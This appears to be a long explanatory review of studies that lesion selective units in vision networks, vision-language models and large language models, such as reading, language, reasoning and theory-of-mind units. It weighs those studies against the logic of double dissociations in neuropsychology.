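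Prince and colleagues also compared the network with the brain as further support. They used its face units to predict the average response of the fusiform face area to 515 photographs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the measured responses. Predictions from the features of a network trained only to tell people apart had a correlation of 0.32, although that network could identify individuals with about 84% accuracy. The photographs showed everyday scenes, however, and they note that a test with many individual faces might favour the specialist network.

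A different kind of experiment also suggests that selective areas respond to general visual patterns. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from scratch to predict brain activity in four selective areas, including the face area and the visual word form area, which responds to writing. They then repeated the training without photographs containing each area's preferred category. Most of the selectivity remained, so even a network trained without faces developed face-selective units.

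Khosla and Wehbe conclude that selectivity is a sensitivity to general patterns that the preferred category happens to share with other images. Their experiment shows that a face area's responses to things other than faces contain enough information to reconstruct its preference for faces. It does not show that a visual system deprived of faces would develop the same preference, because their networks were trained on brain responses from people who had seen faces all their lives.

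### Networks that learn to read

Prince and colleagues' network had never learned to read, so lesioning its word units could not cause a reading deficit. Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, taught a network to read before lesioning it. They were interested in the visual word form area, a region on the left side of the brain that becomes selective for writing when a person learns to read. One of the researchers, Stanislas Dehaene, has long argued that reading recycles neurons that originally served other kinds of vision.

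Hannagan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to categorise pictures and then to recognise written words regardless of case, font and size. A restricted set of units became selective for reading. Lesioning these units impaired the network's recognition of words but not pictures, which on its own is a single dissociation.

Their result also depends in part on the wiring. The network reproduced the properties of the visual word form area particularly well when the researchers gave some of its units a built-in bias towards connecting with the word outputs, which favoured those units for reading from the start. Neither Dobs and colleagues nor Prince and colleagues built in such a bias, so the specialization in their networks owes more to training.

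Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, looked more closely at what reading units respond to. They retrained image-recognition networks on written words, and a small subset of units became specialised for the learned script. These units were sensitive to particular letters and to their position counted from the left or right end of the word, which lets a network tell FORM from FROM.

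The number of word-selective units is an unreliable measure of how well a network reads. Agrawal and Dehaene found fewer English-selective units in networks that had learned both English and French than in networks that had learned only English. They attribute this to their design, which gave every network 1,000 word categories. A bilingual network therefore learned only 500 words in each language and probably used fewer units for them.

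### A reading lesion in a vision-language model

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, so one model can be tested on a broader range of tasks, such as reading a word, solving a puzzle and matching a sentence to a picture. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used such models to imitate dyslexia, a persistent difficulty with reading in people of normal intelligence.

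Their main model was Qwen2-VL-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. It converts an image into vectors, which a language model of 80 blocks then processes together with the text of the question. The researchers defined units as the outputs of the "gate" matrices in the language model's feed-forward parts. Setting one of these outputs to zero switches off the neuron it scales. They showed the model written words, scrambled words, faces and objects, and ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to the words than to the other images.

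They measured reading with a screening test in which the model views a string of letters and decides whether it is a real English word. They removed more and more of the top-ranked units until accuracy on 400 strings fell below 65%, one standard deviation below the average human score. This required removing 6.89% of the units. They then tested the lesioned model on 100 new strings.

They compared reading with two other abilities. Raven's matrices are visual puzzles in which the model picks the shape that completes a pattern, and in the Kempler test it picks which of two pictures matches a sentence supplied as text. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the same layers. The table gives the reported changes in accuracy relative to the intact model.

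| Units removed | Deciding whether a string is a word | Visual puzzles | Matching sentences to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-selective | −32% | No significant change | +10% |
| Random, same layers | −21% | −21% | −13% |

The researchers enlarged the lesion until reading failed, so the finding is which abilities survived, not how much reading declined. A random lesion of the same size damaged all three abilities, so the puzzles were not spared just because they are hard to disrupt. The word-selective units must matter less for the puzzles than typical units in the same layers do.

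The two lesions also pass the stricter test, because reading was worse after the word lesion and puzzle performance was worse after the random lesion. They still do not form a double dissociation, because the random lesion also harmed reading.

The researchers also found a hint of the opposite effect. Removing word-selective units chosen from the attention outputs lowered the puzzle scores faster than the reading scores. The same happened with word-selective units in the component that processes the image and in the link between that component and the language model. Selectivity for written words was therefore a good guide to a unit's importance for reading in only one part of the model.

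Honarmand and colleagues chose to lesion the feed-forward layers partly because lesions there spared the puzzles. This weakens the main result, because the sparing was a criterion for choosing the lesion as well as an outcome. There were only twelve puzzles, so each is worth more than eight percentage points. The researchers averaged over 20 runs that used different localizer images but the same puzzles, so their statistical tests do not reflect how the model would do on other puzzles.

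Results from two more models, Molmo-72B and the much smaller Pixtral-12B, partly offset this concern. Both recognised more than 80% of the strings correctly when intact. In both, lesioning the word-selective units significantly impaired reading but did not significantly change puzzle scores.

The lesion may not have impaired reading in the ordinary sense. Some of the lesioned model's wrong answers were blank or meaningless, which suggests a general failure to respond to an image of a single word. In others, the model copied the letters correctly but misjudged them. For example, when shown the invented word "creat", it spelled the word accurately but described it as an English verb. That error concerns knowledge of English vocabulary more than the ability to see letters, and the lesioned units were in the language model, not in the part that processes images. Testing the model on the same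 strings as typed text would help separate these two abilities. If it failed there too, the deficit would be in judging words in any form.

The 10% gain on the sentence test is also hard to interpret. Honarmand and colleagues compare it with reports of strong visual and spatial skills in some people with dyslexia. But the prompt required the model to finish its answer in a set format, and the damage might have changed how reliably it did so.

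The parallel with dyslexia is looser than the title implies. Dyslexia affects people as they learn to read, but the model had already learned when it was lesioned. Its condition is closer to alexia, the loss of reading after brain damage such as a stroke in the visual word form area. The lesioned units also resembled that area less than their name suggests. The most word-selective units predicted the area's activity better than random units did, but only in sets of up to about 1.25% of the model's units, far fewer than the researchers removed.

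Honarmand and colleagues looked for a split between sound and spelling within reading. The lesioned model lost 8% on items that depend on sound, such as "beaf", which is not a word but sounds like one. Its loss on items with swapped letters, such as "golve", was close to the usual threshold for significance but did not reach it. The researchers describe this as a phonological deficit, a problem with the sounds of words, in a model that has never processed speech. Dyslexic people tested on the same items lost 9% on the first kind and 6% on the second. Steven Luke and colleagues, who collected the human data, describe the dyslexic people's deficit in the title of their paper as orthographic, a problem with spelling, not phonological.

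A misleading label stuck on an object can change how CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions, classifies the object. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that suppresses the model's understanding of text by altering selected attention heads, between 4.5% and 10.1% of the total in five versions of CLIP. In the two smallest versions, accuracy at identifying printed words from a short list of candidates fell by about 30 percentage points. Altering attention heads was therefore an effective way to impair reading in CLIP, whereas in Qwen2-VL, lesions to attention outputs impaired performance on the puzzles more. The difference may be due to the models or to the methods, since the CLIP lesions altered whole heads and the Qwen2-VL lesions removed single units chosen by a localizer.

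## Language-selective units in large language models

Honarmand and colleagues chose units in a vision-language model by their preference for written words. In earlier work, published in 2025 at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked in text-only models for units that serve language as a whole. They located such units in 18 models by contrasting sentences with strings of non-words, and lesioned ten of the models, none with more than 13 billion parameters.

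### What the lesions did to language

Three benchmarks measured the damage. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. SyntaxGym has 30 more grammar tests. GLUE has eight broader tasks, such as judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three benchmarks and the ten models.

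| Share of units set to zero | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.125% | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.25% | 55.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5% | 47.8% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 70.9% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues summarise the effect of the smallest lesion with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Ablating the language-selective units gave a *d* of 0.8, conventionally considered a large effect, and ablating random units gave 0.1.

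The larger lesions destroyed the models' fluency. Five intact models completed the prompt "The quick brown fox" with the familiar sentence. Ablating 1% of each model's units, chosen for language selectivity, made Mistral-7B repeat the word "fool" and the other four produce fragments. After random lesions of the same size, four of the five still completed the sentence correctly, but Gemma-2B replaced the dog with a lamb.

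The averages hide large differences between models. In Gemma-2B, the smallest lesion removed 46 units and lowered SyntaxGym accuracy from 80% to 38%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest lesion removed 163 units and left accuracy at 80%, and a 1% lesion (1,310 units) lowered it to 54%. With 1% of units removed, four of the ten models scored within four points of chance on BLiMP.

The chosen units kept their preferences on new stimuli. Much like the brain's language areas, they responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded more to ordinary language than to equations, computer code or random characters. Small sets of language units predicted activity in people's language areas better than random sets did, but the advantage was no longer significant with 0.5% or 1% of a model's units, the lesion sizes that did the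 most damage.

### Why this is not a double dissociation

The experiment shows that language-selective units matter much more for language than random units do, but it tests no other ability, so it cannot show a single or double dissociation. The table above would look the same if every ability depended on the language-selective units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show the human pattern of lost language and spared thought. In their account, a model without its language units cannot understand its input, which is all language, so it fails every task. People with global aphasia can show which abilities they have kept because an examiner can test them without words, for example with a chessboard.

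Some tasks for text models use almost no natural language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used sums written only in digits and a task in which the model repeats the last of four random tokens. They did not lesion language-selective units, but if a model could still do such tasks after losing those units, that would be evidence that the lesion spared nonlinguistic abilities. Han and colleagues later disrupted language while sparing reasoning in much larger models, but they selected neurons by attribution patching and used a different kind of lesion.

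The language lesions harmed some GLUE tasks far more than others. Performance fell most on judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and whether its tone is positive, and least on deciding whether a passage answers a question and working out what a pronoun refers to. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the last two tasks may rely on units that are not specific to language. The difference could also be a floor effect, since half of the ten intact models scored below 51% on GLUE overall.

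### Reasoning units and the problem of difficulty

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that serve abilities other than language. They searched for a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network, a set of regions that become more active as a task gets harder, whether it involves words, numbers or shapes. Their localizer contrasted 100 hard sums, on numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, on numbers up to 20.

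This contrast selects units that respond more to harder problems. Both conditions involve addition and subtraction, so a unit used in every calculation responds equally to both, scores near zero and is not ablated. Ablating the selected units may impair any demanding task, so if the lesion impaired mathematics and spared grammar, the cause could be that the mathematics was harder. A fair test would need a language task as hard as the mathematics.

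The contrast also confounds difficulty with the size of the numbers. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found feed-forward neurons strongly tuned to numerical magnitude in all 17 models they examined. Such a unit could pass the localizer just by responding more strongly to 173 than to 4.

The test was a multiple-choice version of the MATH benchmark, with 4,914 questions at five difficulty levels and four possible answers to each. If the chosen units handle demanding problems, removing them should reduce accuracy more at the harder levels. AlKhamissi and colleagues report this pattern in three of ten models (Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B). Phi lost the most accuracy, but its figures fit the prediction poorly.

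| Level | Intact | Reasoning units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 52.3% | 38.4% | 49.9% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 40.5% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 35.1% | 28.4% | 37.3% |
| 5 (hardest) | 31.9% | 27.3% | 35.7% |

The lesion reduced accuracy by 14 points at the easiest level and by fewer than five at the hardest. Guessing gives 25%, so at the hardest level the model was only seven points above chance before the lesion. As a share of accuracy above chance, the losses from level 1 to level 5 are 51%, 56%, 42%, 66% and 66%. These relative losses are closer to the prediction, but those for the hard levels are calculated from margins of a few points.

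In Llama-2-13B, the lesion cut average accuracy from 29% to 25%, which is chance. Gemma-7B lost between three and five points at every level, with no clear trend. In these three models, lesioning the reasoning units lowered accuracy by about 3 to 10 points more on average than lesioning random units. In the other seven, the average scores after the two kinds of lesion differed by less than two points.

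### Units for reasoning about other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. They tested the lesioned models on ToMi, a set of short stories in which somebody moves an object and the model must choose which of two places a character thinks it is in. The character missed the move and has a false belief in 231 questions, and saw the move in the other 389. Removing units chosen with false-belief stories should mainly lower accuracy on the false-belief questions.

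They found specialized units of this kind in four models. The table shows two models with clear effects and two without. Each cell gives accuracy on false-belief questions, then on true-belief questions.

| Model | Intact | Theory-of-mind units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% / 75.3% | 64.5% / 75.3% | 76.6% / 68.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6% / 68.4% | 49.4% / 69.9% | 59.9% / 58.0% |
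| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7% / 86.4% | 17.8% / 98.5% | 17.8% / 96.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% / 59.4% | 77.1% / 56.6% | 46.9% / 60.1% |

The two Llama models pass the stricter test described earlier. Each did worse on false-belief questions after losing the theory-of-mind units, and worse on true-belief questions after losing random units. This does not necessarily show a crossed deficit in two kinds of social reasoning.

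A change in which answer the model favours could produce the same scores. The right answer is the object's former location in a false-belief question and its present location in a true-belief question. A lesion that makes a model favour the present location will therefore lower the first score and raise the second, even if the model understands the stories as well as before. Phi seems to have changed in this way. A model that had only lost the ability would guess and score about 50%, but Phi scored 18% on false-belief questions and nearly 100% on true-belief ones, and random lesions had almost the same effect. Mistral-7B's 15-point loss on false-belief questions had looked specific, but when AlKhamissi and colleagues doubled the lesion to 2% of units, its score fell to 40% on those questions and rose to 72% on true-belief ones.

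AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves call the results for reasoning and theory of mind mixed.

### A larger test of the reasoning and theory-of-mind units

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa and colleagues (2025), including AlKhamissi and Martin Schrimpf from the original study, applied the same two localizers to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics and visual reasoning. They removed 1% of units and compared the damage with that of 15 random lesions per model.

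Ablating the chosen units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones on any of the six benchmarks. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the arithmetic units did more damage than ablating the theory-of-mind units, so this pair of lesions fails the stricter test. This would be expected if the arithmetic contrast picks out units that matter for demanding tasks in general, but the experiment does not establish that explanation.

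As a further control, Jamaa and colleagues removed the 1% of units with the lowest *t*-scores, which hurt performance on MATH more than removing the highest-scoring units did. This control is harder to interpret. They describe the low-scoring units as the least involved in the task, but the lowest scores are strongly negative, like that of unit C in the earlier table of invented units. Units with such scores respond reliably *more* to the easy sums, so they might well matter for mathematics. Units with scores near zero would have been a better choice for the uninvolved group.

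The follow-up did not retest the language localizer, so these failures are not evidence against the original finding on language units. That finding has faced a different objection.

### Language units or outlier units

In many transformers, a few entries in the vectors that pass between blocks have far larger values than the rest. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) notes that these outliers keep the same position in the vector from layer to layer. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few of them, which changes less than 0.0001% of the parameters, significantly disrupts BERT, an early and influential language model. The effect varied across four other models, including GPT-2.

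Hanna and colleagues argue that AlKhamissi's method may have selected these outliers, because a search for large differences in activity tends to find units with large activity. They add that setting such a unit to zero pushes the network far outside its normal range, so the collapse in language could reflect general damage.

The way AlKhamissi and colleagues count units makes this plausible. An entry that stays large through all 18 blocks of Gemma-2B counts as 18 units, so two or three outlier positions would count as 36 to 54 units, about the size of the 46-unit lesion that halved the model's SyntaxGym score. Random lesions also affected Gemma-2B strangely. Its average score was 68.9% after they removed 0.5% of units and 60.3% after they removed 1%. One of the three random draws could have caused this drop by including a few critical units.

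Large activity alone cannot give a unit a high *t*-score. Multiplying all of a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the standard deviations and the gap between the means by 20, so the score stays the same. To pass the localizer, an outlier must respond reliably more strongly to sentences than to non-words. Some outliers might, since the 2022 paper links their behaviour to token frequency, and non-words tend to break into rarer fragments than ordinary words.

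Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the same kind of localizer on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected the top 1% of units twice, from separate halves of the data. The two selections shared 1.03% of their units, about what two random sets of that size would share. If the localizer always picked outlier units, the selections would have shared many more. With the real labels, they shared between 63% and 95%, depending on the grammatical rule.

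This control shows that the localizer does not pick outliers for every contrast, but some outliers may still respond to the contrast between sentences and non-words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced the activity of their grammar units with its average, which leaves an outlier at its usual large value, and this still did more damage than random lesions. Their results varied widely between models, however. Setting the units to zero lowered scores by an average of 21 points in Gemma-3-4B and by less than one point in a DeepSeek model.

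No published study appears to have tested directly whether outliers explain the effect of ablating the original language units. The test would be to find the units with the largest typical activity, count how many are language-selective, and repeat the ablation with those left intact. If the models still lost their grammatical ability, outliers could not be the explanation.

The function of outliers is also unsettled. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested a design that gave small models, of up to 290 million parameters, another place for these values, but they reappeared in the same fixed positions at the first token. They may steady the attention mechanism, act as a constant offset or serve the training process. If they help with every kind of input, removing them would harm far more than language.

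*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the choice of units matters. Researchers disturbed units in models that name pictures and compared the models' errors with those of patients with aphasia. Disturbing random sets of units reproduced the patients' errors as well as disturbing localizer-chosen sets of the same size. The comparison pooled the patients, so it could have missed differences in how well each set matched individual patients.

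### Looking for a language network by another route

To avoid lesions that leave a model unable to read, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's attention heads and feed-forward layers that are enough to perform a task. They tested each circuit by keeping its connections intact and replacing the activity everywhere else with activity from an altered input. They accepted the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five tasks that tested grammar and word knowledge and five that tested abilities such as recalling capital cities and keeping track of objects.

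The circuits for the five language tasks overlapped little, though they should overlap heavily if a model had one language network. The median overlap, measured as the connections two circuits share divided by the connections in either, was 0.15 between two language circuits and 0.11 between a language circuit and a circuit for another ability. Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one language task typically recovered 11% of the performance on another language task, but only 1% to 5% transferred between language tasks and the rest. Recovery was small even within language, though it does separate the two groups of tasks.

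Much of the disagreement may arise because the two methods detect different things. Hanna and colleagues found their circuits by comparing sentences that differ in a word, such as "keys" and "key". As in attribution patching, this comparison misses anything that the model needs equally for both sentences. The contrast between sentences and non-words favours units that respond to ordinary text in general. A model could therefore have many separate circuits for particular rules of grammar as well as a common set of units that it needs for all text.

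## Language against reasoning in larger models

An experiment can show that a model loses language but keeps reasoning only if the lesion leaves the model able to read the question. Han and colleagues published such an experiment in August 2026, using six models that do well on both grammar and reasoning. They chose neurons by attribution patching instead of a localizer. Hanna and colleagues had earlier asked a similar question using circuits from smaller models and reached a more cautious answer.

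### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues based their tasks on four networks that neuroscientists have found in the human brain. The language network responds to words and sentences. The multiple-demand network supports arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. A third network is active when people predict how objects will behave, and a fourth when they work out what someone else thinks or feels. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers.

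| Domain | Tasks | Example | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" (stand) | "The actress" (stands) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = (3) | 130 − 129 = (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in a bath (floats) | A heavy iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition (sad) |

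Some tasks came from existing benchmarks. For 13 of the 18 physical and social tasks, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote templates that the researchers checked by hand.

A model got credit for a pair only if it preferred the right answer to both versions, so guessing would score 25%. Han and colleagues used a task with a model only if the model scored at least 60% on it, and then kept only the pairs the model got right. OLMo-2-32B reached 60% on 35 of the 46 tasks, and Qwen2.5-72B did so on all 46. Before this filtering, the six models averaged 81% on physical reasoning, 83% on social reasoning, 84% on language and 85% on formal reasoning.

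### How many neurons the tasks share

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest attribution scores. They then measured the overlap between each pair of tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

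The smallest of the six models, Mistral-Small-24B, has about 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, so each list contains 1,311. An overlap of 12.9% means that two lists share about 300 neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 76. Two lists drawn at random would share one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, but only a quarter as many as tasks in the same domain.

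The neurons for the four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers of the model, and only the language neurons are also common in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first processes the wording and then reasons about the content.

The researchers also used an algorithm to cluster the 46 tasks by overlap, without giving it the domain labels. The resulting groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement only by chance. The researchers had set the number of groups to four, so that number did not come from the data.

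### What the lesions did

Overlap shows which neurons two tasks share, but not whether the tasks depend on them. Han and colleagues therefore lesioned the neurons chosen for one task while the model did another. For example, they ran the model on "132 − 129 =" but gave the 0.1% of neurons chosen for subject-verb agreement the values they have on "130 − 129 =". If those neurons help with subtraction, the model should become more likely to answer 1.

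Across all 2,070 pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the losses for each domain in percentage points. The last column shows how much the domain's own tasks lost when the lesioned neurons came from other domains.

| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, this domain's tasks |
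|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning strongly affects the average of 25.9 points because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs and it has the largest loss. If each domain counts equally, the average is 19.1 points.

Language gives the clearest result. Replacing the language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on tasks in the other domains by less than half a point. Replacing the neurons of the other domains hardly affected language. Language and formal reasoning form a double dissociation that passes the stricter test. The published averages do not separate every pair of domains, but they put an upper limit on the unintended losses. Of the 38 tasks outside language, 20 are formal reasoning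 tasks. If no domain improved after the lesions, the language lesion lowered formal reasoning by at most 0.46 × 38 / 20, or 0.9 points. By the same calculation, the formal reasoning lesion lowered language by at most 0.7 points. The intended losses were 20.4 points for language and 32.0 for formal reasoning, so the double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues is about 0.2. This is close to the highest value possible with these losses, because the index can never exceed the smaller intended loss.

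The result for social reasoning is much weaker. Lesioning social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by 7.9 points, while lesioning other domains' neurons lowered them by 3.7. Neither comparison reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.07 and 0.15). Because these are averages, lesioning the physical reasoning neurons alone could even harm social tasks more than lesioning the social neurons does, and that pair of domains would then fail the stricter test. The evidence for four separate systems is therefore firm for language and formal reasoning and moderate for physical reasoning, but social reasoning shows only a tendency.

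The overall pattern appeared in every model. The loss within a domain ranged from 18.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B to 26.4 in OLMo-2-32B, and the loss across domains from 2.1 to 3.8. The four model families have different developers and training data, so the pattern is unlikely to result from the quirks of any one family.

### Could difficulty or wording explain the result?

The intact models were about equally accurate in the four domains, which removes the simplest difficulty confound. If Han and colleagues scored the lesions on the filtered pairs, as their description of the method implies, every task started at 100%. Tasks with equal accuracy can still differ in how easily damage disrupts them, as Bullinaria's simulations showed. But if formal reasoning lost 32 points only because it is fragile, other lesions of the same size should also have hurt it badly. They lowered its accuracy by 1.9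 points.

These lesions also serve as controls for one another, because they all change the same number of neurons and each targets neurons the model uses for something. They are a more demanding comparison than random neurons, most of which would probably do nothing.

A model might also appear to have separate systems for physical and social reasoning when it only distinguishes their topics, since physical tasks mention objects and materials and social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this by running the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that represents the meanings of words but fails at reasoning. It scored 77% on language, 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. The reasoning scores are below the chance level of 25% because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a question.

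GPT-2 showed some separation between domains, but most of it came from language. Without the language tasks, the overlap within domains was 1.57 times the overlap across domains, compared with 2.67 times with all four domains. The six large models had ratios from 3.5 to 5.9. Han and colleagues conclude that separation depends on a model's ability to do the tasks.

This control is limited because a model that answers both versions of a question alike gives attribution patching little difference to trace, so its rankings of neurons may be mostly noise. GPT-2's failure shows that similar wording does not automatically produce similar rankings, but it leaves open whether a capable model reuses neurons across a domain because the tasks require the same reasoning or because it exploits a shared feature of the prompts. The control also tests only overlap, since Han and colleagues report no lesions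 in GPT-2.

In a second control, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by four kinds of text similarity between their prompts and compared each grouping with the four domains.

| What the grouping used | Agreement with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors) | 0.39 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe word vectors) | 0.36 |
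| Shared vocabulary | 0.12 |
| The vectors that Qwen2.5-32B first assigns to each token | 0.04 |

Shared neurons match the domains much better than any measure of the text does. Han and colleagues also found that two tasks in the same domain share more neurons than their similarity as text would predict. The difference was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations of neuron overlap after they controlled for vocabulary, word vectors or token vectors, but only 0.14 after they controlled for sentence meaning. Similarity of meaning therefore appears to account for a good part of the overlap, though not all.

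### Larger lesions

A lesion of 0.1% is an arbitrary choice, so Han and colleagues also measured overlap for the top 0.05%, 1% and 5% of neurons in all six models. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the smallest lists and 1.4 times for the largest. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because any two lists share more neurons as they grow.

They repeated the lesions at these sizes only in Qwen2.5-32B. The figures below count the four domains equally.

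| Share of neurons replaced | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

A 5% lesion causes nearly as much loss in other domains as a 0.1% lesion caused in its own domain. Domain-specific neurons are thus concentrated at the very top of the rankings. Lower-ranked neurons matter for several kinds of task, so a lesion that includes them impairs performance in every domain to some extent.

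The supplement illustrates the double dissociation with a lesion of this larger size. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. They repeated the question after separately setting the top 5% of language neurons and the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons to zero. With the language neurons zeroed, the model still described the physics correctly but made errors in grammar and word forms. It wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions about the physics when the physical reasoning neurons were zeroed.

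This is the only evidence from free writing, and the output closest to what a neurologist would observe in a patient. But it is one answer to one question, and the researchers chose the 5% ablation size to make the effects visible in a single answer. They do not report how often the model showed the same pattern on other questions.

### What the replacement and the tasks leave open

Some of the sparing of other abilities comes from the altered-input replacement method itself, as the section on choosing and switching off units explained. The effect of a lesion also depends on how much the two versions of a question differ. Most language and arithmetic pairs differ by one word or number, while in many physical and social pairs the whole scenario changes, so the same neurons receive more misleading information. This may partly explain why physical and social tasks lost about four points when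 other domains' neurons were lesioned, while language tasks lost only 0.4.

Han and colleagues answer the objection by repeating the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B, setting the chosen neurons to zero and to average values. As the earlier table for this model showed, these neurons still did more damage in their own domain than elsewhere. Each domain also lost more from its own neurons than from those of other domains. When other domains' neurons were set to zero, language lost 0.3 points, formal reasoning 0.4, social reasoning 0.8 and physical reasoning 1.3. The double dissociation between language and formal reasoning remains, but the effect is well under half as large for language and about a fifth as large for formal reasoning.

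The paper's description of this check as giving "similar results" is therefore accurate for the direction of the effects but not for their size. The check also covers only one of the six models, and it uses the same neurons, so it can't show the role of neurons that attribution patching didn't select.

The tasks in a domain also resemble each other in form. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which shows the model two labeled scenarios and asks for the label of a third. In the published example, the labels are "absorbs" and "reflects", and the answer is one of these two words. A neuron that only detects the template would score zero, because the template is the same in both versions. But a neuron that helps the model compare the third scenario with the other two and copy the right label would score highly in all seven tasks, even if it had nothing to do with physics.

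Three of the social tasks use a similar template. If neurons for the template explain the overlap among physical tasks, the physical lesions should harm those three social tasks more than the other six. The published averages combine all nine, so they can't be used to test this prediction. Physical reasoning shares more neurons with other domains than any other domain does (4.7%, compared with 1.0% for language), as this explanation predicts, but a system for general knowledge about everyday events would also produce this pattern.

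Format is less likely to explain the results for formal reasoning. The arithmetic tasks appear both in digits and in words, such as "one hundred and sixteen plus six hundred and ninety-five equals", and the logic tasks appear both in English and in symbols. The researchers report that arithmetic problems in different formats draw on the same neurons, and that arithmetic and code tasks, which look very different on the page, share more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning.

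The language domain tests a narrow set of skills. Five of its eight tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, including three on agreement between words like "this" and "these" and the noun that follows. The others test the gender of pronouns, words such as "any" that need a negative context, and the category a thing belongs to, as when a list of jewels ends in "and other gems". No task measures whether the model understands a sentence. After the language lesion, the models still answered questions written in English about rubber ducks and Ali's feelings. The lesion therefore impaired the models' ability to choose the right word form but left comprehension largely intact. People with global aphasia have lost both abilities, so the parallel with them is weaker than it looks.

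Han and colleagues took their domain labels from neuroscience, but they acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner, and that they assigned these tasks to domains based on what they know of the corresponding brain networks. For example, they count judging whether an act is immoral as social reasoning because they expect it to engage the network for thinking about other minds. A few wrong labels would not undermine the finding that groups of tasks depend on different neurons, since mislabelled tasks would make the domains look less distinct, but they would matter for the broader claim that the model's organisation mirrors the brain's.

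### Circuits for grammar and for other abilities

Hanna and colleagues took their question from the same review that contrasts language and thought in people with brain damage. The review distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to do things that draw on other abilities. Han and colleagues use "formal reasoning" to mean mathematics, logic and code, so Hanna's formal tasks are called form tasks below.

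The five form tasks test subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words that need a negative context, category membership and the plurals of invented nouns. The functional tasks include identifying which of two people received a gift, tracking which object is in which box, naming the colour of an object from a list, choosing an end date for a war that is later than its start date, and recalling capital cities.

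Hanna and colleagues describe a circuit as faithful when it does nearly as well as the whole model. They measure performance by how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit − altered) / (intact − altered)

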